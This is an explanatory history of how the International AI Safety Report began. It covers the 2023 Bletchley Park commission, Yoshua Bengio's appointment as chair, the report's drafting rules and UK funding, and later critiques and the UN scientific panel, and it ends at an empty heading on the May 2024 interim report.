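# How the International AI Safety Report began: the Bletchley Park commission and the May 2024 interim report

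## How the Bletchley Park summit came to commission the report

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of the scientific evidence on what advanced AI systems can do, what risks they pose, and how developers and governments might manage those risks. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the independent researchers who write it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate experts to advise him. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), traces the review's mandate to the AI Safety Summit that the UK held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the countries attending agreed to support a "State of the Science" report. An interim edition followed in May 2024 as the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, and the first full edition took the present name in January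 2025.

Rishi Sunak, then UK prime minister, called a meeting on "frontier AI" at Bletchley Park, the Milton Keynes estate where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. About 150 people attended on 1 and 2 November 2023, including ministers, company heads, academics and civil society leaders, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

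The governments defined "frontier AI" in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which they agreed on the first day and the UK government published. The term covered highly capable general-purpose models, able to do a wide variety of tasks, that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It also covered narrow systems with harmful capabilities at that level. The definition has no fixed threshold, so the frontier moves whenever a company releases a more capable model.

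The signatories, including the United States and China, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from such models and named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as areas of concern. They promised to build a "shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of the risks. The Declaration does not mention a report. The agreement to produce one came a day later, in a separate document.

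Sunak also used the summit to launch the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a UK government body for testing advanced AI models and doing research on their safety. He complained that, until then, only the companies that made new models had been testing them. AISI, which became the AI Security Institute in 2025, later hosted the report's secretariat.

### The search for an "IPCC for AI"

Nearly everyone who wanted a scientific report on AI had the same precedent in mind, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body that assesses climate research for governments but does no primary research itself. Its scientists gather published research into large assessment reports, each with a summary for policymakers, and put the drafts through several rounds of outside review. The work is slow; *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy (2025)* counts six assessment reports in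 37 years.

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, made an early comparison to the IPCC in a speech at the G20 summit on 10 September 2023, saying the world would need "a similar body to the IPCC for climate" (European Commission, 2023). A few days later, she returned to the idea in her State of the Union speech, calling for a global panel of scientists, technology firms and independent experts (ANSA, 2023).

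Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt published a more detailed version in the Financial Times on 19 October. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind and by then ran the AI company Inflection; Schmidt was a former chief executive of Google. Their article, which Suleyman's website carries as *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023), argued that lawmakers did not yet understand what they were proposing to regulate. It proposed an International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS) that would regularly evaluate the state of AI, its risks and its likely timelines. Computer scientists would staff and lead the panel "rather than political appointees or diplomats". The panel would not do primary research or make policy proposals, which Suleyman and Schmidt thought would keep it free of the conflicts of interest that come with both. They also hoped that companies would give a trusted body information before any law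 required it. Where companies held back, the panel would rely on public information.

Suleyman and Schmidt modeled their proposal on parts of the IPCC. They wanted its authority, its practice of synthesizing research, and a broad international membership, but they left out the diplomats. They aimed the proposal at the Bletchley summit, which was less than two weeks away.

Sunak took up the same precedent on 26 October, in a speech at the Royal Society. He said that the world had no shared understanding of the risks, and that any understanding it reached would have to keep up with the technology (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He would therefore propose a global panel of experts, nominated by the governments and organisations at the summit, to publish a "State of AI Science" report. He credited the IPCC as his inspiration and named no one else. The idea was plainly in circulation,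 but whether he got it from Suleyman and Schmidt, from von der Leyen or from his own officials is guesswork.

The fuller IPAIS proposal came out the next day through the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank. Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023), in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, described a new organisation with its own stable funding, open to experts from around the world and without regulatory power. It would concentrate on safety and security and leave other AI questions to other forums. The proposal went beyond the newspaper article by saying that the panel would also help to produce measures of AI progress where agreed ones were missing.

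Seven people signed:

- Mustafa Suleyman
- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of Carnegie
- Ian Bremmer, a political scientist
- Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND
- Philip Zelikow, a historian and former US official
- Eric Schmidt
- Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic

Two of the seven, Suleyman and Amodei, ran companies whose products the panel would assess. That doesn't discredit the proposal, but it is relevant to the principle that the panel should protect corporate intellectual property so that "all major actors feel comfortable sharing information". The signatories had a practical reason for this principle, since a panel without company data would know much less. They left three issues for further discussion: funding, governance and how to win broad international support.

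Outside observers doubted that the UK could achieve something so ambitious. Gill (2023) wrote *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, on the day of Sunak's speech. Gill credited the prime minister with wanting to understand the facts before regulating, but called the summit "narrowly focussed and hastily organised" and questioned whether the UK could lead for long in a field where the United States, the EU and China were the main players.

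### The mandate of 2 November

The terms of the commission fill about a page, which the UK government issued as *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). It is a statement by the UK as chair of the summit. The countries at Bletchley Park, it runs, had agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report on these conditions:

- The writers would summarise the best existing research and identify where further research was most urgent.
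- They would produce no new material. This kept the job small enough to do quickly. It also meant that on questions where the best evidence sat inside companies, the writers could draw only on what the companies chose to release.
- They would make no policy or regulatory recommendations, though the report should "help to inform" policy at home and abroad.
- They would keep to frontier AI, a scope that the UK called "narrowly defined".
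- They would publish before the next AI Safety Summit.
- The report would complement work by the UN, by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and by the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative. Its analysis would inform the UN's new AI Advisory Body.

The ban on recommendations probably did the most to make agreement possible, although the statement does not explain the ban. The countries at Bletchley had or were preparing very different rules. The EU had its AI Act, the United States had voluntary commitments and an executive order, and China had its own governance framework. They had already acknowledged in the Declaration that their approaches might differ. All of them could support a report that described risks without judging anyone's laws. The IPCC has a wider brief, since it also assesses options for adaptation and mitigation.

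Limiting the report to frontier AI was more contentious. In its summary of the discussions, the UK government recorded "a range of views as to which risks should be prioritised", and many participants wanted bias, disinformation and other present harms tackled with the same urgency as frontier risks. The mandate was still limited to frontier AI, but the interim report covered general-purpose AI instead.

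The chair's statement gave the deadline only as "the next AI Safety Summit", which could have meant either of two events. According to the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), South Korea was to co-host a "mini virtual summit" within six months, and France was to host a full in-person one after a year. If the deadline was the South Korean summit, the writers had half a year. They took roughly that long to produce the interim edition, which came out on 17 May 2024, days before the summit in Seoul.

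António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had launched the UN's Advisory Body the week before the summit. In *Secretary-General's Statement at the UK AI Safety Summit*, Guterres (2023) said the UK's proposed report could "play an important role in informing" the body's work. He also said the body would deliver preliminary recommendations by the end of 2023. That was months before any report could exist, so the report could at best inform the body's later work.

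The statement does not mention funding or any right of governments to approve the text. It also does not mention later editions, although it refers to sustaining a shared understanding "as capabilities continue to increase", which is hard to do with one report.

### Who agreed

The chair's statement lists 29 countries and the European Union. Other official accounts give other numbers, and the differences come down to three countries.

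The day before the summit opened, the UK government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), had 27 governments besides the British hosts, including New Zealand but not Chile or Mexico. The Declaration of 1 November lists 28 countries and the EU, with Chile but not New Zealand. The list for the report, dated 2 November, is the same as the Declaration's with Mexico added.

| Document | Countries, with the UK | Chile | Mexico | New Zealand |
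|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government attendee list, 31 October 2023 | 28 | no | no | yes |
| UK government text of the Declaration, 1 November 2023 | 28, and the EU | yes | no | no (joined October 2024) |
| UK government statement on the report, 2 November 2023 | 29, and the EU | yes | yes | no |

The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) introduced the familiar figure of 28 countries and the EU, which is correct for the Declaration but one country short for the report. Neither document explains why Mexico supported the report but is not listed under the Declaration.

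The figure of 30 came later. In its background note to the full report, the UK government wrote that "30 nations agreed" at Bletchley to have the report developed, and the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) referred to "the 30 nations present" in a 2025 ministerial letter. Most likely, someone counted the entries on the list of 2 November and took the EU for a nation. This would be an easy mistake, since a note at the foot of the statement allows "countries" to include international organisations. The figure could also come from the 30 countries, the original 29 and New Zealand, that had nominated advisers by the time of the interim report. But those nominations came after the summit, and the claim is about who agreed at it.

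The word "agreed" also needs some care. The UK wrote the statement as chair and listed the 29 countries and the EU as "represented"; they did not issue it jointly, as they did the Declaration. The longer summary from the same day uses even weaker wording, saying that all countries in attendance "welcomed the UK's initiative" to deliver a report.

### A panel that publishes, or a panel that advises

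At the close of the summit, Sunak said that he had proposed a global expert panel to publish a State of AI Science report and that "the whole international community has agreed" (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*). He added that every country had committed to nominate experts and that Bengio would chair the first report.

The written mandate differs from the proposal of 26 October, in which the governments' nominees were to publish the report. Under the mandate, a week later, the UK "has commissioned" Bengio as chair, supported by a group of leading academics. The experts from the participating countries sit on an Expert Advisory Panel, whose role is to advise. Sunak presented this arrangement as the original proposal carried out, and few listeners would have noticed the difference, since both included a report, an international panel and a reference to the IPCC.

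The UK gave no reason for the change in either the statement or the summary, but the obvious explanation is a lack of time. Sunak announced his panel a week before he needed agreement on it, and a body that publishes in its own name needs rules for membership, voting and sign-off that some thirty governments can accept. The UK could commission a chair on its own, as long as it found a willing scientist. The first deadline was perhaps six months away, so the UK could hardly have spent half that time negotiating procedure. It may also be that officials never thought of the two as different designs, and that "a panel to publish" was a speechwriter's shorthand.

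This choice affected the text, because authors who answer to a chair can include a finding that some government dislikes, while a panel of government nominees that works by consensus may have to bargain over it. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling (2026)* liked the IPCC as a model for AI, but noted that its consensus structure had left it open to pressure from governments with an interest in low estimates of risk, and that its reports had tended to understate the pace of climate change. In his foreword to the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) wrote that it had been important to him that the UK agreed to "complete independence" for the scientists writing it.

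The panel design would have given governments ownership of the conclusions. A government finds it much harder to dismiss conclusions its own nominee has signed than advice its nominee gave and others were free to ignore. The workshop participants wanted a body that was insulated from political pressure but kept the legitimacy of broad participation, and they regarded this as a problem of political design at least as much as a technical one. Guterres told the summit that universality meant "one country or group of countries cannot dominate". He was speaking about his own Advisory Body, but the remark could also have applied to the British report. The UK government's account of his meeting with Sunak that day, *PM meeting with Secretary-General of the United Nations António Guterres* (2023), described the report as "driven by the UK".

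Commissioning a chair was probably the better choice for a first edition on a short deadline, because a negotiated panel might well have had nothing to present in Seoul. But it made the report's credibility depend heavily on one appointment, since a government that disliked the result could dismiss it as Britain's report or the chair's.

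## Why Yoshua Bengio was made chair

In its statement commissioning the report, the UK government cited two credentials for Bengio as chair. He had won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, and he sat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board. The government did not explain in the statement why it chose him over anyone else.

The UK government's press release of the same day gave more reasons. It called Bengio the most-cited computer scientist in the world, the founder of the Montreal research institute Mila, and an adviser to both the UK government and the UN, and said this made him "uniquely placed to lead this work". Ministers mostly mentioned the prize and a nickname. Sunak introduced him as the "godfather of AI", and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, did much the same in the Commons a week later, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial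 Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023).

Two officials gave a franker account to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November (*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had represented Sunak in preparing the summit, thought it an achievement for the UK to "persuade" Bengio. One MP asked whether a report that 28 people had to agree on would be out of date by the time it appeared. Clifford replied that officials had wanted Bengio partly because he "saw the urgency" and was willing to promise a report in time for the next summit. He added that UN processes traditionally take a long time. Emran Mian, a senior official at DSIT, said the government had got to know Bengio through the advisory board of its AI taskforce.

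So officials knew him, and he was willing to work to their deadline. No other candidate appears in these accounts, and any further reasons are inference. He was an academic, and the UK was asking other countries not to nominate people with "big commercial interests". He was not British, which must have helped because the UK was organising the report but wanted everyone to accept it. His UN seat also gave the project a supporter inside the UN, the organisation most likely to see it as a rival.

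It is less clear how much say other governments had. Donelan told the Commons that the countries at Bletchley had agreed that Bengio would lead the report, but according to the formal statement, the UK commissioned him "as host". In Mila's *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK*, Bengio said he was honoured to have been "appointed by the UK Government". He later wrote of an "international mandate" that followed a resolution by 30 countries, in a blog post about the interim edition, *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024). Britain probably made the appointment and the other countries accepted it, which would be consistent with both descriptions.

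### His standing and his government roles

Bengio made his name in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, which underlies nearly all of today's advanced AI. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for that work with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. He was also a professor at the Université de Montréal and scientific director of Mila, one of three institutes at the centre of Canada's national AI strategy. He had been interested in the ethics of AI for some years. Hemmadi (2023), in *Montreal's Bengio to lead international effort to study frontier AI*, reported for the Canadian news site The Logic that he helped to steer a declaration of ethical principles for the field in December 2018.

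His formal link to the UK government was eight weeks old when the summit opened. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), a team of researchers that the government had set up to evaluate risks from advanced models, announced its first seven advisers on 7 September, in a progress report. Bengio's fellow members included:

- Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems act as people intend) who had led a team at OpenAI
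- Anne Keast-Butler, director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ
- Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser
- Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges

Clifford, who told MPs how hard the UK had worked to get Bengio, had served with him on the small board since September, as its vice chair.

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute at the summit, and Bengio apparently stayed on. Donelan still named him among the experts on the institute's advisory panel on 13 December, six weeks after he became chair, in a later session of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) inquiry.

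Bengio had a similar position in Canada, as co-chair of the government's advisory council on AI, and he had urged Canadian lawmakers to pass Bill C-27, which contained the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. François-Philippe Champagne, the minister whom the council advised, welcomed the appointment. He told Hemmadi that "Yoshua played a big role here" and cited the choice as an example of Canada's leadership on AI governance.

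### What he had said in public

In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio recalled that he had read about AI safety but had not taken the arguments seriously until ChatGPT convinced him that the technology was moving much faster than he and his colleagues had expected. He had been a strong proponent of AI's benefits and found it hard to accept that progress in his own science might not always be good.

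During 2023 Bengio became one of the best-known scientists warning of catastrophe from AI. By the time of the summit he had signed at least three prominent open letters, according to Hemmadi's (2023) interview, *Bengio backs creation of Canadian AI safety institute, will deliver landmark report*. One called for a pause in developing more powerful models, another for the world to give more priority to reducing the risk of human extinction, and a third for more spending on safety.

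In an interview in London on 3 November, the day after Sunak announced the appointment, Bengio said that research on AI safety and governance was growing quickly, and gave some of the credit to open letters about the risks. He had signed such letters himself, and was about to review that research.

He also argued for licensing in the interview. Under the voluntary arrangement that companies had just accepted at Bletchley, governments would get access to new models and look for dangers. Bengio wanted to put the burden of proof on the companies. To get a licence, a developer would have to show independent scientists commissioned by the government that its system was safe. Regulators would then monitor the company and could withdraw the licence if it misbehaved.

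### The case against him

All this made him an odd choice to lead a report that would make no policy recommendations, because his own opinions about policy depended on scientific questions that his writers had to assess. A licensing system of the kind he described works only if tests can show that a model is safe, and any review of the field has to take a position on whether they can. The case for a pause is much stronger if the chance of a catastrophe is substantial, which the writers also had to assess. A chair's opinions can influence a report like this without his distorting anything, through the questions he puts first, the studies he chooses to discuss, and the weight he gives to a worry for which there is little evidence either way.

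LeCun, Bengio's fellow Turing laureate and then chief AI scientist at Meta, disagreed with him about the danger itself and thought the warnings did harm. On 29 October, four days before the appointment, LeCun published a post, reproduced by DailyAI, accusing the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would suit their own companies. He also told another critic of AI in the post, "You, Geoff, and Yoshua are giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open AI research. He regarded the doomsday scenarios as "preposterous" and counted Bengio, Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell as exceptions in an academic community that mostly favoured openness, according to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*.

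LeCun had a stake in the question, since Meta released its models openly, though The Decoder thought he was expressing his own beliefs. His complaint still mattered for the report. Clifford told MPs that the release of open models was among the big questions the summit had left unanswered, and one side in that dispute regarded the chair of the scientific review as an opponent. Bengio was later fairly balanced on the subject. In his 2025 talk he said that openly released models speed up research, including his own group's safety work, and help spread power, but that nobody can stop bad actors from removing their safeguards.

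Other critics were less concerned with whether catastrophe was plausible. Some AI scholars argued that warnings like Bengio's and Hinton's distracted from bias, discrimination and job losses, which people were already suffering. The UK had already settled a similar disagreement at the summit, on paper, in favour of frontier AI, and appointing Bengio could look like doing so again.

Bengio was also advising the British government, which had commissioned the review, and in particular the institute that would house his secretariat. The press release presented this work as a qualification, but it gave anyone who suspected that this was Britain's report a reason to doubt that the review was "independent". The report would also have to assess how well the institute's kind of testing works. The taskforce had promised that all its appointments would follow the department's normal policy on conflicts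 of interest, but such policies mostly cover private interests, and this difficulty came from his public role.

### The replies

Bengio responded to the charge of distraction at a public event in London on the day of the interview, saying that governments should deal with both sets of risks. He developed the point in TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, a July 2024 interview, eight months after he became chair. He compared present harms and extreme risks to adaptation and mitigation in climate policy, where one is shorter-term and the other longer-term but both are necessary. He also said he had campaigned on AI and human rights for much longer than he had talked about existential risk, and the 2018 declaration supports this at least in part.

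TIME's interviewer pressed Bengio on whether governments have limited attention. Bengio thought the opposite was happening, and pointed to the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order, both of which covered the whole range of risks. These are decent examples, but a law or an executive order has room for more subjects than a two-day summit or a report written in six months. Mian had told MPs that the split between people worried about present risks and people worried about existential ones was "massively oversold". As an official defending his guest list, he had an interest in saying so, but he could point to a published list of the civil society groups that had attended. The interim report itself was a better answer, because it also covered bias, disinformation and the labour market.

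The ban on recommendations was a second protection, and Bengio accepted it readily. It prevented him from using the report to call for a pause or for licences, but it did little about emphasis or tone, and Ireland later complained about the tone of the interim report. In a blog post, Bengio noted that the report made no policy recommendations, "as requested", but he also went beyond summarising evidence into mild advocacy. He included among its main takeaways that societies should "take advantage of our collective agency to do so as soon as possible", where "do so" means shape the course of AI.

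Bengio's other answer was to keep his opinions separate from his role as chair. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview for the launch of the second full edition, for example, he discussed the report's findings as chair. But he spoke as an AI researcher and, in the article's words, "not in his role as chair" when he argued that an international agreement on AI was in countries' "rational interest" and compared it to the management of nuclear risks.

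The practice is honest, but it works only if journalists print the distinction and readers notice it. In the 2025 talk, Bengio summarised the report and then, in the same half hour or so, set out his own proposal for "scientist AI", systems that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. He called it "my proposal", so the audience could tell it apart from the report, but it gave him a stake in one answer to a problem that the report surveys. By January 2026 his new research had made him more optimistic about AI safety "by a big margin", as he told Goldman (2026) of Fortune.

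None of these replies fully answers the objection, but it would probably have applied to any equally famous chair. Hinton shared Bengio's fears and LeCun rejected them, so any of the three laureates would have brought a public position with him. A less prominent scientist might have seemed more neutral, but ministers would have been less likely to read the result. The UK could also have appointed two chairs who disagreed, though this would have slowed the work somewhat.

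Bengio's appeal to officials was also connected to his critics' objections. Clifford wanted someone who felt the urgency, and in the autumn of 2023 the eminent scientists most willing to give up half a year at a few days' notice were likely to be those who already thought the danger was grave.

Governments do not seem to have held his opinions against him. He and Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel laureate, later co-chaired the first report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published in July 2026. That report also left out recommendations, which Mila said was to keep the panel's work from becoming politicised. His return is good evidence that governments found him acceptable, though they may not have thought him impartial.

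### His own fear of interference

Bengio's critics expected him to exaggerate the risks, but he expected pressure to understate them. In the interview of 3 November, he and Hemmadi discussed the IPCC. Companies and countries with large resource sectors had reportedly lobbied to weaken its conclusions, and Bengio worried that his report could face the same pressure. The most obvious sources would be AI companies and the governments that host them, some of which would also nominate his advisers.

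He thought the tight timetable could limit the interference. This is plausible, because lobbyists need time to get hold of a draft, find the sentences that threaten their interests, and persuade a government to object. With six months from commission to publication, there would be few drafts and little time between them. But the rush would also weaken honest criticism, because the specialists Bengio planned to consult in ethics, national security, biosafety, chemical weapons, and the social and political sciences would have to read and respond as quickly as any lobbyist.

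A six-month deadline could protect only the first edition. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* records that the UK kept Bengio on as chair for 2025. The next two editions took about eight months and a year, respectively.

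## Who did what: the chair, the UK secretariat and the advisory panel

The UK government published the rules for producing the report on 1 February 2024, about halfway between the summit and the interim edition. *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets them out in 33 short paragraphs, which give everyone but the chair a role in drafting, advising or organising. Paragraph 17 matters most, because it gives the chair the final decision on the report's scope, writers and content, "including wording in the final version".

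For the interim edition, Bengio had 16 writers, 26 senior advisers and a panel of 32.

| Who | Chosen by | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | UK government | Decides scope, writers and final wording |
| Writing group (16) | Chair, with the secretariat's advice | Drafts the text |
| Senior advisers (26) | Chair | Guide and support the writers |
| Expert Advisory Panel (32) | 30 countries, the EU and the UN, one nominee each | Meets at least twice and comments on drafts |
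| Secretariat | UK government | Forms and convenes the panel, recruits writers, collates comments, coordinates edits |

The rules called for experts with "a breadth of views", and Bengio seems to have looked for them. His senior advisers included Stuart Russell, who shares many of his fears, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for debunking inflated claims about AI. One of the writers, Deborah Raji of Mozilla, had made her name by exposing bias in commercial AI systems.

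The secretariat did the administration, and some of that work was closely related to the text. Its staff advised Bengio on whom to appoint as writers and how to make the report suitable for policymakers, and they coordinated the edits after the panel had commented. They appear in the list of contributors as a "UK Government Secretariat hosted by the AI Safety Institute", together with one outsider, Benjamin Prud'homme of Mila, Bengio's institute. Mila also supplied one of the writers and the scientific coordinator, Sören Mindermann.

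### The panel members

The government announced the panel on the same day as the rules, while Donelan was visiting Bengio in Montreal. In its press release, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, Bengio said that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration would "all have a hand in its writing". This overstated their role, since under the rules their nominees could only comment on the report.

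Many of the nominees were academics, such as Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but at least twelve were serving officials. The United States nominated Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce, France nominated Guillaume Avrin of its enterprise directorate, and the UK nominated its chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean. Japan nominated Hiroaki Kitano, the chief technology officer of Sony, despite the UK's request about commercial interests. The UK could do little about this because the rules let each country choose its own nominee.

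The panel could only advise, so the officials on it were probably an asset. They knew what ministers needed explained and could take the findings back to their departments. In his foreword, Bengio thanked the panel for first helping to shape the report's scope and later commenting on the full draft.

### Settling a disputed sentence

Panel members could raise objections to the draft at meetings chaired by Bengio, and the secretariat would collate their comments. If members disagreed, Bengio and the secretariat would look for wording that both sides could accept. If they found none, Bengio would decide. The panel would then receive a near-final version, and a member who still objected could have the differing view noted in a footnote or an appendix, as Ireland's nominee did.

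A panel member who objected to a sentence could not block it at any stage, but could have a dissent recorded. That option gave panel members some influence, because a chair who wants governments to use his report would rather not print a complaint from one of their nominees and will probably compromise to avoid it. The rules did not extend the option to writers or senior advisers. If they lost an argument, they had only a general disclaimer that the report did not represent the views of any individual contributor.

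In the IPCC, representatives of 195 governments approve each summary for policymakers line by line, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). A government that objects to a sentence can block it until the wording changes, whereas a member of Bengio's panel could only ask for a footnote.

### How independent the writers were

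The chair had the final say, so no government, including the UK's, had a formal right to change a finding. This is the best evidence for the "complete independence" that Bengio said the UK had agreed to. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) later went further, stating that there had been "no industry or government influence over the content" of the January 2025 edition, which was written under the same rules. That can't be literally true, because the panel included government officials and existed to influence the content. Presumably the UK meant that no government had control.

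The objections to the report's claim of independence concern the UK's role in producing it, not the content of the text. The UK paid for the work, held the copyright and provided the secretariat.

Crown copyright is the weakest of these objections. It gave the UK ownership of the published text but no right to edit it, and the government released the interim report under an open licence that lets anyone reuse it. But ownership made the report look British. The interim report carried a DSIT research series number, and the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) listed it as the third of the institute's "products", after its safety tests and testing software.

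The secretariat's role is a more serious concern because people who collate comments decide, even without any bad intent, which ones to group together and which to put in front of a busy chair. AISI hosted the staff who handled the comments, and it was also among the organisations the secretariat thanked for comments and feedback on the interim report. The rules did not require the secretariat to publish the comments or a record of the edits, so outsiders cannot check how much this affected the report.

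It is also unclear who agreed to the rules. Pouget and colleagues wrote that the UK had set them "unilaterally", while the UK government has said that the chair and the panel agreed to them. The panel is very unlikely to have negotiated them as a body, since the government published them on the day it announced the members. The panel may well have endorsed them later.

Pouget and colleagues found several faults in the process, but they did not accuse the UK of interfering with the text, and they called AISI's knowledgeable secretariat "a significant boon". "Complete independence" therefore seems a fair description of the writers' control over the wording. It is too strong for the whole arrangement, because the rules protected the writers less from the UK than from the other 29 countries. The UK government chose the chair, employed most of the staff around him and decided whether to keep him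 on.

### What the UK paid Mila

The UK has published notices of two contracts with Mila, for different editions of the report. The first was worth £200,000 before tax and covered the final report of January 2025 and "an interim publication", according to DSIT's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The department awarded it without competition, saying that only Mila could supply the services "owing to technical reasons". It did not explain those reasons or describe the work in any detail.

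Oddly, DSIT recorded the contract as concluded on 16 August 2024, three months after the interim report came out. Mila may have done its share of the first edition under an earlier arrangement, or the paperwork may have been completed late.

The second contract, worth £720,000, paid for the 2025–26 edition. DSIT's *International Resource* (2025), a notice published that April, explains this contract much more fully than the first. AISI needed an outside organisation to find, employ and pay the people who would produce the report, including the technical specialists who wrote it, designers and proofreaders. DSIT confirmed the award on 19 May, for work from June 2025 to the end of March 2026.

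This was again a direct award, justified mainly by Bengio's role as chair. He was a "direct Ministerial Appointment", and DSIT considered it essential that the writers be accountable to him. Employing them through his own institute would create "a direct link" between them and the chair, which no other organisation could offer.

This supports the case for independence in one respect, because the writers answered to Bengio and Mila and were not on the British civil service payroll. But the UK still provided the money, which went to Bengio's own institute because he was the chair. DSIT recorded that it had prepared a conflicts assessment. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), a commentary on Bengio's public roles, reports that when a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would publish the assessment, a minister replied that the law required only confirmation that it existed.

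Kahl also reports that an AISI programme that funds alignment research later awarded up to £697,756 to a project Bengio leads at LawZero, a non-profit he founded. The grant goes to LawZero, not to Bengio personally, and ministers said the programme's advisory board, on which he sits, has no part in choosing projects. Kahl doesn't allege wrongdoing, but he objects that each body checks its own decision and nobody is visibly responsible for looking at the decisions together. His objection seems fair. A reader of the report can't tell whether anyone in government has considered what it means for AISI to host the chair's secretariat and also fund his research.

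### The Carnegie and Oxford critique

In July 2024, two months after the interim report, the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative held a workshop on what should come next. Pouget and colleagues published the resulting paper that August, calling the interim report the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks from advanced AI and listing what it lacked.

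The report covered only the risks of general-purpose AI. It therefore left out recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which already affect a great many people, and the benefits of AI, which many governments care about at least as much as the risks. Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich. The initial mandate ran for a single year, which Pouget and colleagues took as a tacit admission that later editions might need a different design.

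They did not think that one better report could fix all this. Bringing in more countries and more subjects would win political support, but it would also slow the work down and give governments more to fight over. So they proposed two reports:

- The UN would produce a broad one every few years, covering benefits as well as risks. Governments would be deeply involved, much as they are in the IPCC.
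- Independent scientists would produce a narrow one at least once a year, on the risks of advanced AI. It would work much like Bengio's, but with a permanent home and wider membership.

Pouget and colleagues considered three possible hosts for the second report. The new network of national AI safety institutes had close ties to the technology, but its few members were politically friendly with one another and did not include China. The OECD had long experience of producing annual expert reports, but it had a reputation as a club of rich nations. The International Science Council, a non-governmental body of scientific organisations, was the least politically contentious of the three but had the least reliable funding. None was ideal, so Pouget and colleagues advised continuing the British process until something could replace it.

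### The search for a permanent home

By January 2025 the UK had agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the secretariat until they settled on "a suitable long-term international home". It expected talks at the UN and in the network of safety institutes to inform the choice, according to the UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*.

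No such home seems to have emerged. The OECD gained a seat on the advisory panel but did not take over the report. A November 2025 supplement, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), lists eight secretariat staff at AISI and five at Mila, and the text was still Crown property. The secretariat was still "sitting in the UK AI Security Institute" when the second full edition came out in February 2026, according to a press release from the chair's office, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Nobody appears to have announced a move since.

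The UN General Assembly established its own scientific body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in 2025. Its 40 experts come from 37 countries and serve in a personal capacity. The panel's preliminary report of July 2026 was much broader than Bengio's British-backed report. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists the seven areas the report covered, including health, education, human rights and child safety.

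In other ways the UN panel resembles the Bletchley project. It reviews existing research every year, and governments do not approve the text. Developing countries had wanted governments to have some say in how the panel ran, but richer countries fiercely resisted any channel for government influence, according to *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* by Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. Pouget and colleagues had advised nearly the opposite of this arrangement. They wanted the UN to do the slow political work that only it could do, and to leave the quick independent report to someone else.

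The UN panel also started with less than Bengio, to whom the UK had given a rulebook and a staffed secretariat. The UN's member states could not agree on detailed procedures and left the panel's leadership to write them. Oweke doubted that this would be easy for 40 scattered experts who mostly meet online. He also questioned whether governments could keep the panel free of company influence, since four of its members work mainly for big American technology firms.

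Bengio has led both the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report, and he is the clearest connection between them. The panel has not replaced the report or taken over its secretariat. Mila announced the UN report without mentioning the International AI Safety Report. The panel's next report is due in time for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027. Plans for the British-backed series are less clear. Bengio's last documented term as its chair and the Mila contract both ended on 31 March 2026, and by November Kahl had found no sign of a renewal.

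## What the May 2024 interim report said and how it was received

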